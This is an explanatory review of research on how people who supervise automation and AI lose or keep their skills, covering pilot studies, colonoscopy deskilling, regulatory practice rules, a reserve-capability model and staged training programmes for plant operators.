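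How pilots supervise automation may also affect which skills they retain. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time on autopilot, but only 7% when they flew by hand without a flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (r = 0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who closely follow what the automation is doing retain their cognitive skills better. However, with 16 pilots, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation with navigation errors runs from about 0.09 to 0.83. Inattentive people might also navigate badly regardless of how they had spent their time on autopilot.

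These results give mixed support to manual-first training. The manual skills that lasted were ones pilots had first learned thoroughly, and Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply if future courses put less emphasis on those skills. But the skills needed to work out what has failed lasted less well, and refresher training did not obviously fix this. Pilots who at least sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings at their airline did no better with the three faults, possibly because airlines keep practising the same few faults.

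### Recent practice and long experience

Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, had 30 airline pilots fly five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. The pilots were overconfident, and their average performance fell below the US airline standard. That average doesn't show whether pilots need better initial training or more recent practice. To find out, researchers have compared pilots with different histories of training and practice.

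In the doctoral thesis *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots at a British low-fares airline. Each flew an approach with one engine shut down and without an autopilot, automatic thrust or flight director. Cloud hid the runway, so they had to climb away on the remaining engine. An examiner rated 78% of the pilots' flying as desirable and 22% as tolerable, meaning not necessarily dangerous but no example to others. All the pilots had just passed their annual licence check in the same simulator, so the results may overstate their usual manual skill.

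The pilots had flown between zero and ten approaches by hand in the previous month, with an average of three. After allowing for total flying hours, those who had flown more kept a steadier speed on the approach (r = −0.44 between the number of approaches and the variation in speed). Career hours in less automated airliners were not significantly related to how accurately pilots held their speed, height or direction. Ebbatson concluded that a strong foundation of manual experience "may be insufficient" to prevent decay.

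Pilots with more manual flying hours made smaller control inputs, especially with the rudder during the climb on one engine. This was the strongest correlation with either kind of experience (r = −0.51).

The thesis lists twelve significant correlations for recent practice and six for long-term manual experience, but these counts probably exaggerate the importance of recent practice. The published p-values imply that Ebbatson used a two-sided test for long-term experience but a one-sided test for recent practice, which looks only for an effect in the expected direction and is easier to pass. With two-sided tests for both, only five of the twelve correlations for recent practice remain significant, while all six for long-term experience do. Chance alone would produce three or four significant correlations for each kind of experience, since each was tested against more than 70 measures. The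 link between recent practice and steadier speed remains clearly significant with a two-sided test and matters for safety, but the thesis doesn't show that the effect of earlier manual experience had worn off completely.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, tested 126 randomly selected pilots from a European airline. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, give more detail. The autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown in gusty wind and low cloud, and the pilots had to fly the approach to Munich by hand. They came from four groups with very different amounts of practice:

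| Group | Pilots | Landings in past 30 days | Years since flight school | Total flying hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 16.1 | 5.8 | 3,438 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 2.4 | 12.2 | 7,204 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 16.6 | 18.1 | 11,276 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 3.5 | 24.4 | 14,969 |

Long-haul first officers had left flight school about six years more recently than short-haul captains, but had made only about a seventh as many landings in the past month. These differences make it possible to separate the effect of recent practice from that of time since training. Long-haul pilots were less accurate, and route type was the best predictor of accuracy. Haslbeck and Hoermann concluded that recent practice predicted accuracy significantly better than time since flight school or total flying experience.

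The difference in aircraft could also account for part of the gap, as Haslbeck and colleagues acknowledge. The short-haul pilots flew an Airbus A320 and the long-haul pilots flew a larger A340, and each group used a simulator of its own type, though Airbus designed the two to handle alike. Ebbatson's study doesn't have this problem, because all its pilots flew the same type.

Some of the gap may also reflect how hard pilots tried to correct small errors. On the vertical path, 78% of the flying by short-haul pilots showed frequent corrections, compared with 57% for long-haul pilots, who more often left a steady error uncorrected. All the pilots were told to fly as accurately as possible, so perhaps those who were out of practice chose a style that took less effort.

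Neither study included people who had never flown by hand, and neither measured how quickly a pilot's lapsed skills improve with practice. An early manual course could still be useful if it made refresher training faster. But an employer can't assume that someone who flew well by hand ten years ago can do so today.

### Colonoscopies without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studies what happened to this rate at four Polish centres when AI began to mark suspicious growths on the screen.

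The centres introduced the AI in November and December 2021, then used it on some days and not on others as part of a randomised trial. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and after its introduction. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the system.

The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Any loss of skill would therefore be skill decay rather than never-skilling, and would have happened despite their long experience without AI.

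But after the AI arrived, the doctors still did 648 of 1,382 examinations (47%) without it. That is only 18% fewer unaided examinations than in the earlier period, which seems too small a drop to erode a skill built over decades. It seems more likely that their way of looking changed. After weeks of watching for the AI's marks, a doctor might search the screen less actively even when the AI was off.

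The design leaves room for other explanations too:

- **Different patients.** The later patients were younger (a median of 59 years, compared with 62), and more of them were men. Younger patients have fewer adenomas, and men have more. The drop remained after an adjustment for sex and for being over or under 60 (odds ratio 0.69). But the reasons for examination also differed between the periods, and for more than a third of patients they were unknown.
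- **More work.** The figures imply that the centres did 1,382 eligible examinations after the introduction, compared with 795 before, even without the first 100 at each centre. Doctors with a fuller schedule may have looked less carefully.
- **Less effort.** Doctors knew whether the AI was on. They may have treated an examination without it as second best, or expected the trial's AI days to matter more.
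- **Other changes over time.** The earlier period began in September and the later one ended in March. Without similar centres that never introduced AI, there is no way to tell what would have happened to the detection rate anyway.

The trial randomised which examinations used AI after AI was introduced, so it allows a fair comparison of examinations with and without AI in that period. Isolating loss of skill would require randomising which doctors were exposed to AI in the first place, which the trial did not do.

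The drop also didn't appear in every measure. Doctors found eight cancers in the later period and six in the earlier one, and the average number of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, barely changed. But both were rare, so the study could have missed a real decline.

Budzyń and Romańczyk first told GI & Hepatology News that the fall, which they had seen in several centres and among most of the doctors, "points to a genuine change in behavior". They were more cautious by December 2025, when they and their colleague Yuichi Mori answered letters about the study. The three called the work hypothesis-generating and said the field needed high-quality clinical studies to determine whether the effect was real.

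In one of those letters, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors may redirect their attention when AI takes over part of the search, for example towards exposing the whole bowel wall. They didn't consider this harmful as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed when the AI is missing or wrong. They recommended scheduled practice with the AI switched off and separate checks on performance with and without it. Another letter, by Levartovsky and Kopylov, cited an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when AI was helping. This fits a change in searching habits, although the experiment measured their gaze with the AI on.

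A longer study found that doctors' detection without AI did not get worse after AI was introduced. An October 2025 editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes how Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at a single centre for three years, using more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved, and the others stayed about the same. Three years is a much better test of lasting decay than three months, but this study was also observational, and the research team included developers of the AI system.

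In September 2026 Gan and Gan proposed a design that could separate lost skill from the other explanations. Teams would take a test of their unaided ability, get a checking tool in random order, and then take further tests without it. Teams still waiting for the tool would let researchers account for changes that affect everyone over time. Some teams, chosen at random, would also get extra training, to test whether replacing the lost practice prevents a decline. In colonoscopy, retesting doctors after a few weeks without AI would also help, because performance should recover faster if the decline came from a habit of attention than if it came from lost skill.

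### A practised supervisor can still be out of the loop

Skill decay takes weeks or years, but even a well-practised supervisor can fall out of the loop in minutes. A person's skills can also fail while they are still in the loop. In the navigation test by Casner and colleagues, pilots lost track of where they were even though they did all the navigating themselves.

Gan and Gan credit Endsley and Kiris's 1995 work on the out-of-the-loop problem with distinguishing immediate awareness from practised skill. In an accident report, a slow or clumsy takeover can look the same whichever of the two is missing, but more manual practice would help mainly when the operator lacks skill.

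*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which hardly any skill could have faded. In a simulated air traffic control task, 204 university students had to spot aircraft that would pass too close to each other and send one to a different altitude. After 25 minutes of instruction, everyone practised by hand for half an hour. Half the students then worked with automation that found and resolved conflicts itself. The other half had automation that only highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, leaving the student to decide whether they would come too close.

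Both kinds of automation handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and missed the same six. Students with the less capable automation resolved the missed conflicts faster. Everyone had worked by hand within about the previous two hours, so skill decay is unlikely to explain why the other students were slower.

The most obvious explanation is that students who still had to judge each pair of aircraft knew more about the traffic. But they also got 90 minutes of extra practice at judging conflicts, so they may have become more skilled too. A third group working entirely by hand, or a test that gave everyone time to study the traffic first, would help separate the two explanations.

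The result is consistent with a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, cited by Griffiths and colleagues. The meta-analysis linked more automation to lower workload and better routine performance, but also to poorer awareness and poorer performance when people had to take over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder, though some studies have not found it.

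The supervisor's condition on the day matters too. Students resolved fewer of the missed conflicts after reporting more fatigue or a higher workload than usual. They resolved more after reporting more trust in the automation than usual. In an earlier experiment by the same group, however, higher trust was associated with slower responses. Manual practice at the start of a career can't prevent a supervisor from being tired, overloaded or poorly informed at the moment of takeover. Leaving supervisors part of the decision might at least keep them better informed, but it would add work during normal operation.

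### What regulators require

Regulators have mostly responded to fading skill by requiring recent practice. Casner and colleagues noted in 2014 that US pilots could go almost two years without flying and still fly in good weather without passengers, but only six months if they wanted to keep flying on instruments. This difference matches the finding that cognitive skills fade sooner than manual ones.

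Gan and Gan report that the current US rule requires airline pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. This is a low threshold. The long-haul first officers in the European study averaged 2.4 landings in 30 days. At that rate they would make about seven in 90 days, more than twice the requirement, yet long-haul pilots flew the manual approach less accurately. The rule also counts landings, but the demanding part of the study's test was the eight minutes of manual flying before touchdown.

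US nuclear reactor operators face stricter requirements. To keep an active licence, they must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to the job. Operators also take an operating test every year, and their requalification includes annual practice of specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

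Requiring regular shifts keeps operators familiar with the plant and its routine operation, and requiring simulator exercises gives them practice with failures.

Aviation guidance on manual flying has been weaker than the reactor rules. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) noted an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to include manual flying in training and ordinary flights. Later that year a working group from government and industry recommended giving pilots opportunities to practise manual flying. Encouragement leaves much of the decision to airlines and pilots. Ebbatson's pilots described a catch-22 in which switching off the automation adds work and a risk of straying from the flight path, but leaving it on lets their skills fade.

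In a 2016 audit, the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots trained to use and monitor automation also stayed proficient at manual flying. The FAA had encouraged more manual practice three years earlier, but it couldn't easily determine how often pilots flew by hand.

Rules for AI may leave a similar gap. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. According to Gan and Gan, it does not specify how those people should stay competent once AI does the routine work.

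### How much skill to keep in reserve

If an employer lets skills fade, it may be too late to retrain people when the automation fails. Gan and Gan show why with a simple model of people who check work with the help of an automated checker. The same arithmetic applies to any skill that shrinks at a steady rate.

Suppose that a team needs a capability of 1 to do the job unaided, loses 10% of its capability in each period, and starts retraining on the day the automation fails. The retraining takes four periods to have any effect. A team that has exactly the required capability when the failure begins will soon fall below it. To have 1 left at the end, it must start with 1 / 0.9³, or about 1.372:

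| Decision | Team that starts with 1 | Team that starts with 1.372 |
|---|---|---|
| First, as the automation fails | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| Second | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| Third | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| Fourth | 0.729 | 1.000 |

The power is three, although the retraining takes four periods, because the first decision comes before any loss. The team must make four decisions with its existing skill, and there are only three intervals between them in which to lose some. The retraining takes effect in time for the fifth decision. In general:

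- starting stock = required capability / (share that survives each period)^(periods until retraining counts − 1)

This result comes from a model, not from measurements. Gan and Gan chose the 10% loss and the four periods for illustration, and a period could be a week or a year. The answer depends heavily on both choices. The team would need to start with about 1.95 if the loss were 20% per period, or about 2.09 with a 10% loss and eight periods of retraining.

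The formula also assumes that nobody improves during the failure, but people who have to work by hand may regain some skill. Scheduled training can also reduce the starting stock needed. If a refresher course will add 0.2 in time for the second decision, a starting stock of about 1.15 is enough. If the automation is back after two periods, or the team can safely stop work, the team needs a smaller reserve or none.

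Gan and Gan measure capability on a scale based on how well people can tell faulty work from sound work, so a reserve of 1.372 does not mean that people detect 37% more errors. With the settings from another of their examples, in which people wrongly reject 5% of sound work, a capability of 1 corresponds to detecting about 30% of errors, 1.372 to about 36%, and 0.729 to about 26%.

The settings come from a larger simulation, in which an organisation weighs the cost of keeping people in practice against the harm from missed errors. Because a better checker leaves fewer errors for people to catch, the organisation pays for less practice:

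| Automated checker | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures also come from assumptions, but they illustrate how an organisation could make a choice that is reasonable on average and still be badly prepared when automation fails. Most of the gap closes within ten periods because retraining starts at once, but in an airliner emergency only the skill the crew has at the start matters.

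To use the formula, an employer must know how quickly its own people lose skill, which is hard to measure. Gan and Gan calculate that even a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases has a standard error of about 0.8 on their capability scale, while the loss in a single period in the intermediate case is about 0.37. To get a usable estimate, an employer would need to combine results from many people or leave longer intervals between tests. The loss rate may also differ between skills. Judging by the pilot studies, steering could fade slowly while diagnosis fades quickly, so each would need its own test and reserve.

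## How can training move from manual to automated work in stages?

Anyone designing a staged course has to decide what trainees do by hand, when to automate part of the work, when to make the automation fail, and what trainees must be able to do before they move on. Experiments offer some guidance on all four, but most tested ways to make a hard task easier for beginners or to train people on an already automated system. They did not test adding automation in steps.

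### Making early practice easier

A trainee's job is easier if software controls all the valves but one. In *Understanding the Impact of Training on Performance*, a review for the US Army, Plott, McDermott and colleagues (2014) pooled experiments on several ways of simplifying early practice. One was part-task training, the parts-first method that Blitch suspected of holding back the drone students. Another, called increasing difficulty, starts learners on an easy version of the whole task and then makes it harder. "Training wheels" prevent errors, for example by locking some of a computer system's functions or showing learners a solved example. Scaffolding gives learners help that is gradually withdrawn.

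The analyses of part-task training and increasing difficulty drew on 37 transfer studies. Plott and colleagues compared people who had trained in each of these ways with people whose training was not simplified, or was simplified less, and used two measures of how well they did later:

- transfer ratio = performance after simplified training / performance after the comparison training
- Hedges' g, a close relative of Cohen's d

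If the comparison group averages 100 points on the later task, a ratio of 0.87 means that the simplified group averages 87.

| Early practice | Transfer ratio | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|
| Part-task training, overall | 0.87 | −0.06 |
| Part-task training, when the parts later happen at the same time | 0.71 | −0.35 |
| Whole task, with changing priorities | 1.27 | +0.74 |
| Increasing difficulty, overall | 1.22 | +0.03 |
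| Increasing difficulty, tested straight away | 1.39 | +0.46 |
| Increasing difficulty, tested after a delay | 0.95 | −0.36 |
| Training wheels, overall | 1.30 | +0.21 |
| Training wheels, when the later task is similar | 1.56 | +0.34 |
| Training wheels, when the later task is more complex | 0.91 | −0.08 |
| Scaffolding, overall | 1.58 | +0.46 |
| Scaffolding, removed on a fixed timetable | 1.56 | +0.29 |
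| Scaffolding, removed as the learner improves | 1.63 | +0.72 |

These averages are less reliable than they look. Plott and colleagues treated multiple results from the same study as independent, which makes chance findings more likely to appear significant. For part-task training, 22 studies produced 65 transfer ratios. The scaffolding figures come from only eight studies. The two measures also give different results for increasing difficulty, probably because twice as many results were available for one as for the other.

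Knowing when each method worked is more useful to a course designer than knowing the averages. Part-task training did no harm when people later did the parts in sequence, like the steps of a start-up procedure, but it did harm when they had to do the parts together, presumably because they had never practised dividing their attention. A better method was to have trainees practise the whole task while changing which part they focused on. A trainee might control both level and temperature throughout, but be told to concentrate on temperature in one run and level in the next.

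Difficulty should probably rise as each trainee improves. This approach had a 36% advantage over raising difficulty on a fixed timetable, which had a 23% disadvantage on its own. The drop in performance after a delay is more worrying for supervisors, because they may not need a skill until long after the course.

Most of the methods helped beginners more than experienced people. However, leaving people to explore a system on their own hurt beginners greatly (g = −1.06) and helped experienced people (+0.34). This suggests guiding trainees closely at first and leaving open-ended problem-solving until later. Unexpectedly, several of the simplifying methods worked less well when an instructor was present. Plott and colleagues had no firm explanation, but suspected that the instructor and the computer had given conflicting feedback.

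The result about simultaneous parts matters most for graded training. The controls of a plant or an aircraft affect one another, so a course in which the trainee only ever handles one at a time is the harmful kind of part-task training. But people in these experiments ended up doing the whole task themselves, which a supervisor normally doesn't, so the harm would mainly appear when the operator has to take over. An operator who may have to run everything by hand after a failure needs to practise doing that. Practising the controls separately matters much less if the operator will only ever have to take over one at a time.

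Practising parts of a task separately can sometimes help even when they have to be done at the same time. In *Transferring from the Simulator to a Live Robotic Environment* (McDermott, Carolan and colleagues, 2013), 39 people learned to steer a small ground robot while finding vehicles and identifying them as friendly, enemy or neutral. All trained in a simulator and drove a real robot a week later. One group practised the parts separately in the simulator and again on the real robot before attempting the whole task. This group had fewer collisions and spent 46% less time on the real robot than the other groups. Its extra practice may partly explain why it had fewer collisions, though McDermott and colleagues didn't think it was the whole explanation.

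The experiment also had a pass standard, which required participants to find and correctly identify every vehicle within a time limit, without a collision or a wrong turn. Only 29 of the 39 met it in the time available, so a course that ended after a set number of hours would have passed about a quarter of them before they were ready.

### Practising with automation that fails

A simulator can also expose trainees to faulty automation. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, tested whether this makes people check automation more carefully. In the study, 24 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. Automatic controllers kept oxygen, pressure, temperature and other readings within limits. When something broke, a diagnostic aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended what to do.

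All the students spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand. In a second session they learned to use the aid, and the experimenters warned them all that it could fail. During this training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for half of the students and worked perfectly for the other half. All the students then supervised the system for 100 minutes. The aid missed two faults in that time and gave one wrong diagnosis at the end.

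When the automation first missed a fault, 80% of the students who had only been warned about misses failed to notice it in time, compared with 18% of those who had already experienced them. These percentages imply 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11, so the result seems to leave out two of the 23 who completed the experiment properly. Even so, a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance (p < .01).

The students first trained on the system manually, but this did little to protect those who had not yet seen the aid fail. They knew how to find a fault by hand and knew that the aid could fail, but most weren't looking when it did. This is evidence against relying on manual practice alone. It also suggests that trainees may need only brief experience of failures, because only 22% of the same group failed to notice the second time the aid missed a fault. In a real plant, however, the first missed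 alarm could have serious consequences.

Experience of missed alarms didn't help the students reject wrong advice. About 74% of them followed the false diagnosis, with hardly any difference between the groups. Most of those who followed it had not checked all the relevant readings, but about a fifth had checked them all and still accepted the advice, so a trainee can learn to open the right displays without learning what they mean.

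An earlier experiment by the same research group, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, produced the opposite pattern. Trainees who had experienced false diagnoses instead of missed alarms later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't watch the system more closely when the aid gave no alarm. People evidently learn to distrust the particular function that failed, so a course has to include both kinds of failure.

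The same problem appeared when people returned a week later. In a further experiment, 45 people trained for three and a half hours with an aid that either was reliable, missed faults, or misdiagnosed them. Those who had trained with an aid that missed faults were very likely to be misled when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Across the experiment, wrong diagnoses caused many more errors than missed faults did.

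Training can reduce automation bias, the tendency to follow an aid's wrong advice or miss what it fails to flag. The experiment with missed alarms shows that training can considerably reduce one of these two errors, and cutting missed failures from 80% to 18% is worth doing. A review of this research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, which is fair if "prevent" means eliminate.

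We can't yet say that simulated failures can replace manual experience. Every student in the experiment with missed alarms had practised by hand first, so the results don't show how people without that practice would have responded. Failures in training also taught people when to check, but not how to keep a plant steady after switching the automation off.

### Practised faults and new ones

Once people notice a fault, they have to diagnose it. A procedure is quick to teach and works well for faults that somebody has foreseen. Teaching how the system works takes longer, but should help with faults that have no procedure.

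In *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention*, Sauer, Hockey and Wastell compared these approaches on the same kind of life-support simulation. One group learned precise procedures for each disturbance, and the other learned how the parts of the system affect one another. The type of training made little difference to how well people controlled the system, although it considerably changed their strategies and mental models. The researchers had expected procedures to be better for practised faults and system knowledge to be better for new ones.

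Eight months later, 17 of the 25 participants returned for another test without having practiced in between. They didn't show the general decline that the researchers expected, possibly because they had trained extensively. But with so few participants, the test could have missed a moderate decline or a moderate advantage for either method. The earlier studies that Sauer and colleagues cite also conflict. In some, people taught procedures did at least as well on new faults as people taught principles, but in another, a "technical story" about the system helped more with new faults than rules for diagnosis did.

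Repeated drill has its clearest benefit on faults that people have practised. Burkolter, Kluge and colleagues, in *Comparative study of three training methods for enhancing process control performance*, divided 40 students into three groups, all learning to handle the same five faults in the same amount of time:

- The drill group followed the steps for each fault five times.
- The second group had three exercises per fault, switching its emphasis between keeping the system steady and finding the fault.
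- The third group did the same, but the instructor also froze the simulation during some exercises and asked what was happening, what it meant and what to do next.

No group did best overall. The drill group did relatively better on practised faults, and the group with the freezes did relatively better on new ones. This pattern was significant for speed of diagnosis but only suggestive for accuracy (p < .10). The freezes also did not improve scores on a test of awareness, which makes it harder to say why they helped.

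The second group's training was less effective than Burkolter and colleagues had hoped, given how well changing priorities had worked elsewhere. One possible reason is that the students did only the emphasised job in each exercise instead of both, which made the method closer to part-task training than to practising the whole task with changing priorities.

A third approach encourages trainees to make mistakes and work out what went wrong. Kluge, Ritzmann and colleagues compared this "error training" with drill in *The interaction of drill and practice and error training with individual differences*. Eighteen apprentices at a German telecommunications company drilled the correct steps for five faults. Another twenty instead got guiding questions and posters with messages such as "The more errors you make, the more you learn!" They could still look up the steps in a manual.

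Nine weeks later, the apprentices correctly diagnosed an average of 45% of the practised faults and 33% of the new ones. The more able apprentices did better on practised faults after drill, while the method made no difference to the less able. Neither method was significantly better for new faults in that analysis. But the two groups came from training centres in different cities, so differences between the centres could have affected the results.

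Error training has worked better in other studies. Kluge and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found an average benefit of d = 0.44, and a larger benefit when people had to adapt to something new. The benefit depends heavily on how much guidance trainees get, which fits the finding that beginners do badly when they explore alone.

Pilots' training for automation failures raises the same question. In van Leeuwen (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Simulating Active Problem Solving in Pilot Training*, 20 private pilots met five failures while learning to use an autopilot in a simulator. Ten heard about each failure and the correct procedure in advance. The others had to work it out using a general strategy:

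1. Notice that the autopilot is behaving abnormally.
2. Identify the faulty sensor or system.
3. Work out what the autopilot can no longer do properly.
4. Switch to another source of information if there is one, or to a simpler level of automation.

The pilots who had solved the problems themselves did somewhat better with new failures, and those who had learned the procedures did somewhat better with repeated ones. Both differences were about half a standard deviation, and neither was significant. With ten people in each group, a difference had to be about 0.94 standard deviations to be significant, so the experiment was too small to confirm either one.

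These studies give fairly good support for drilling common faults and weaker support for practising diagnosis without a script. They don't favour one method for everything. They also show that a test on familiar faults establishes little, because a trainee may have memorised the answers without learning how to diagnose unfamiliar faults.

### When to let the automation fail

Barnett, in *Training People to Use Automation*, recommends building confidence before introducing failures. The proposal has four phases:

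1. Show trainees automation that is obviously useful, preferably by having it do something difficult or tedious, and avoid failures.
2. Teach them more of its functions, because many people stop learning after the first few.
3. Introduce its limitations and common failures, along with what to do about them.
4. Keep up their skills, especially those they seldom use.

Barnett, who worked at the US Army's research institute for behavioural science, worried both that people would rely too much on automation and that they would refuse to use it. Barnett's paper describes a commander who had only basic training on a digital command system and preferred paper maps. He began using the system after his unit drove beyond the area his maps covered. People who can already do a job by hand may need a similar reason to learn a new system, and early failures could discourage them.

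*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) gives some support to this worry. It found that an aid's failures affect users more than their experience of it working reliably. But Barnett's paper only proposes the programme and doesn't report a test of it.

Other courses introduce faults almost immediately. In the experiments on drill and error training, trainees started on their first fault after a short introduction to the system, but the faults were in the plant, and trainees had no diagnostic aid that could fail. Van Leeuwen's course mixed the two approaches. Pilots learned a few autopilot modes in normal flight, then met a failure that affected those modes before moving on to more complicated modes.

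None of these experiments compared early failures with late ones, so the best order is still a matter of judgement, and it probably depends on the trainee's background. People who have worked by hand can go back to doing so if they distrust the automation, so Barnett's caution makes most sense for them. Trainees without that experience have less to fall back on and are more likely to assume that the machine is right, so an early failure may be better for them. Mixing in failures after each new function seems a sensible compromise, since trainees learn what the function is good for before they see it go wrong.

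An air-separation plant in Nanjing, which supplies oxygen for steelmaking, had a practical reason to teach operators both manual control and how automation fails. After an engineer calibrated an important sensor, it read about 2.6% too low. The automatic controller acted on the false reading and disrupted the plant. The operators didn't realize that the controller's actions were abnormal and left it running until an alarm sounded. They then controlled the plant manually, but slowly and inefficiently, and the disturbance lasted six hours.

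*Shadow operator* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2023) describes five-level training software for the plant. Trainees first watch the software change the plant's output. They then take over some of the ten controls, and gradually more. At the third level they operate all the controls but can ask for advice, and at the fourth they can hand control to the software if they get into trouble. At the last level they supervise the software while it is programmed to make wrong decisions, use badly coordinated movements or work from false measurements.

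The levels move from automation to manual work and back. Gradually withdrawing automation didn't help the learners in Clegg and Heggestad's experiment, but trainees at the Nanjing plant also took regular tests that they had to do entirely by hand. The last level is a flawed test of judgement because its mode is chosen at random from nine faulty ones and one normal one. If each is equally likely, a trainee who always switched the controller off would be right nine times out of ten.

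The trial had only two trainees, one taught by the software and the other by the plant's chief operator. Over the last six of 27 manual control tests, the software's trainee averaged 91.7 points out of 100, compared with 85.3 for the other. In three further tests, where the controller made wrong decisions, the software's trainee took over sooner and scored higher. With one person per method, these differences could be due to the trainees rather than the training. Yang and colleagues planned to recruit more trainees.

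### A programme for a plant operator

The following programme is for an operator who will supervise a heated, pressurised tank. Three automatic controllers regulate its level, temperature and pressure, and a diagnostic aid raises alarms and suggests causes. The plant can't shut down immediately, so the operator may have to control all three by hand. The programme's numbers are invented, and an employer would have to adjust them to the speed and danger of the real plant.

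| Stage | Work | Failures | Test to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Control all three readings by hand on a simple simulator | None at first, then obvious ones such as a stuck valve | Move the tank to a new output three times in a row without any reading leaving its limits |
| 2. Shared control | Hand over one controller at a time, predict what it will do, then take it back | Five common faults, with a procedure for each | Diagnose each fault correctly twice, then run all three controls by hand while dealing with one |
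| 3. Full supervision | Supervise the automated tank with the diagnostic aid | Unannounced missed alarms, wrong diagnoses and false sensor readings, mixed with normal runs | Catch at least 10 of 12 failures, take over needlessly in no more than 2 of 12 normal runs, and keep the tank safe |
| 4. Accompanied shifts | Supervise the real plant for two months beside a qualified operator | Faults that the trainee has never practised, in the simulator at the end | Repeat the tests from stages 1 and 3, using the new faults |

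In stage 1, the trainee controls all three readings together, an approach based on the experiments on part-task training. The simulator should begin with slow, gentle changes and speed up as the trainee improves, which experiments also support. The instructor can change which reading matters most from one run to the next. The choice to begin with manual control is partly a judgement, because Kessel and Wickens's experiment gives only modest evidence that manual practice helps people to monitor. The stronger reason is that this operator may have to take over.

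**Stage 2.** The process-control experiments suggest that drill is a reasonable way to teach the five common faults. Adding one controller at a time and asking the trainee for predictions rest on judgement. Wrong predictions would give the instructor an early sign of a faulty mental model. The trainee should also have short spells with all the controllers off, to keep practising coordination after the first stage.

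**Stage 3.** The experiments on failure exposure support using both missed alarms and wrong diagnoses. For each diagnosis, the trainee should say which readings would prove it wrong and then check them. This is a judgement, but it is plausible because the students who caught the false diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings in earlier faults, compared with 49% among those who followed it. Waiting until the third stage to let the aid fail follows Barnett and is also a judgement. It might be wise to introduce failures sooner for trainees who skipped the manual stage.

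The stage 3 test has to include normal runs, or a trainee could pass by switching the automation off every time. A test with twelve automation failures takes more simulator time than one with six, but it stops more weak trainees without failing more good ones. A trainee who catches 60% of failures has a 23% chance of catching at least five out of six, but only an 8% chance of catching at least ten out of twelve. One who catches 90% has about an 89% chance of passing either test.

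To time the test fairly, the examiner should also start the clock when the readings first make the fault visible, not when the software introduces it. The Nanjing plant responds so slowly that every takeover by the two trainees came at least 114 seconds after a wrong decision.

**Stage 4.** The test is delayed because the apprentices diagnosed fewer than half of their practised faults after nine weeks. The two-month gap is a judgement, and a longer one would be a harder test of retention. The faults must be new because the earlier experiments show that success with practised faults may not carry over to others. Operators who pass will still need regular practice.

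A trainee who fails the last test should repeat only the stage that teaches the skill they lacked. Someone who finds the fault but lets the tank swing out of its limits needs more practice in stage 1. Someone who keeps the tank steady but accepts the aid's wrong diagnosis needs more practice in stage 3, with different faults.
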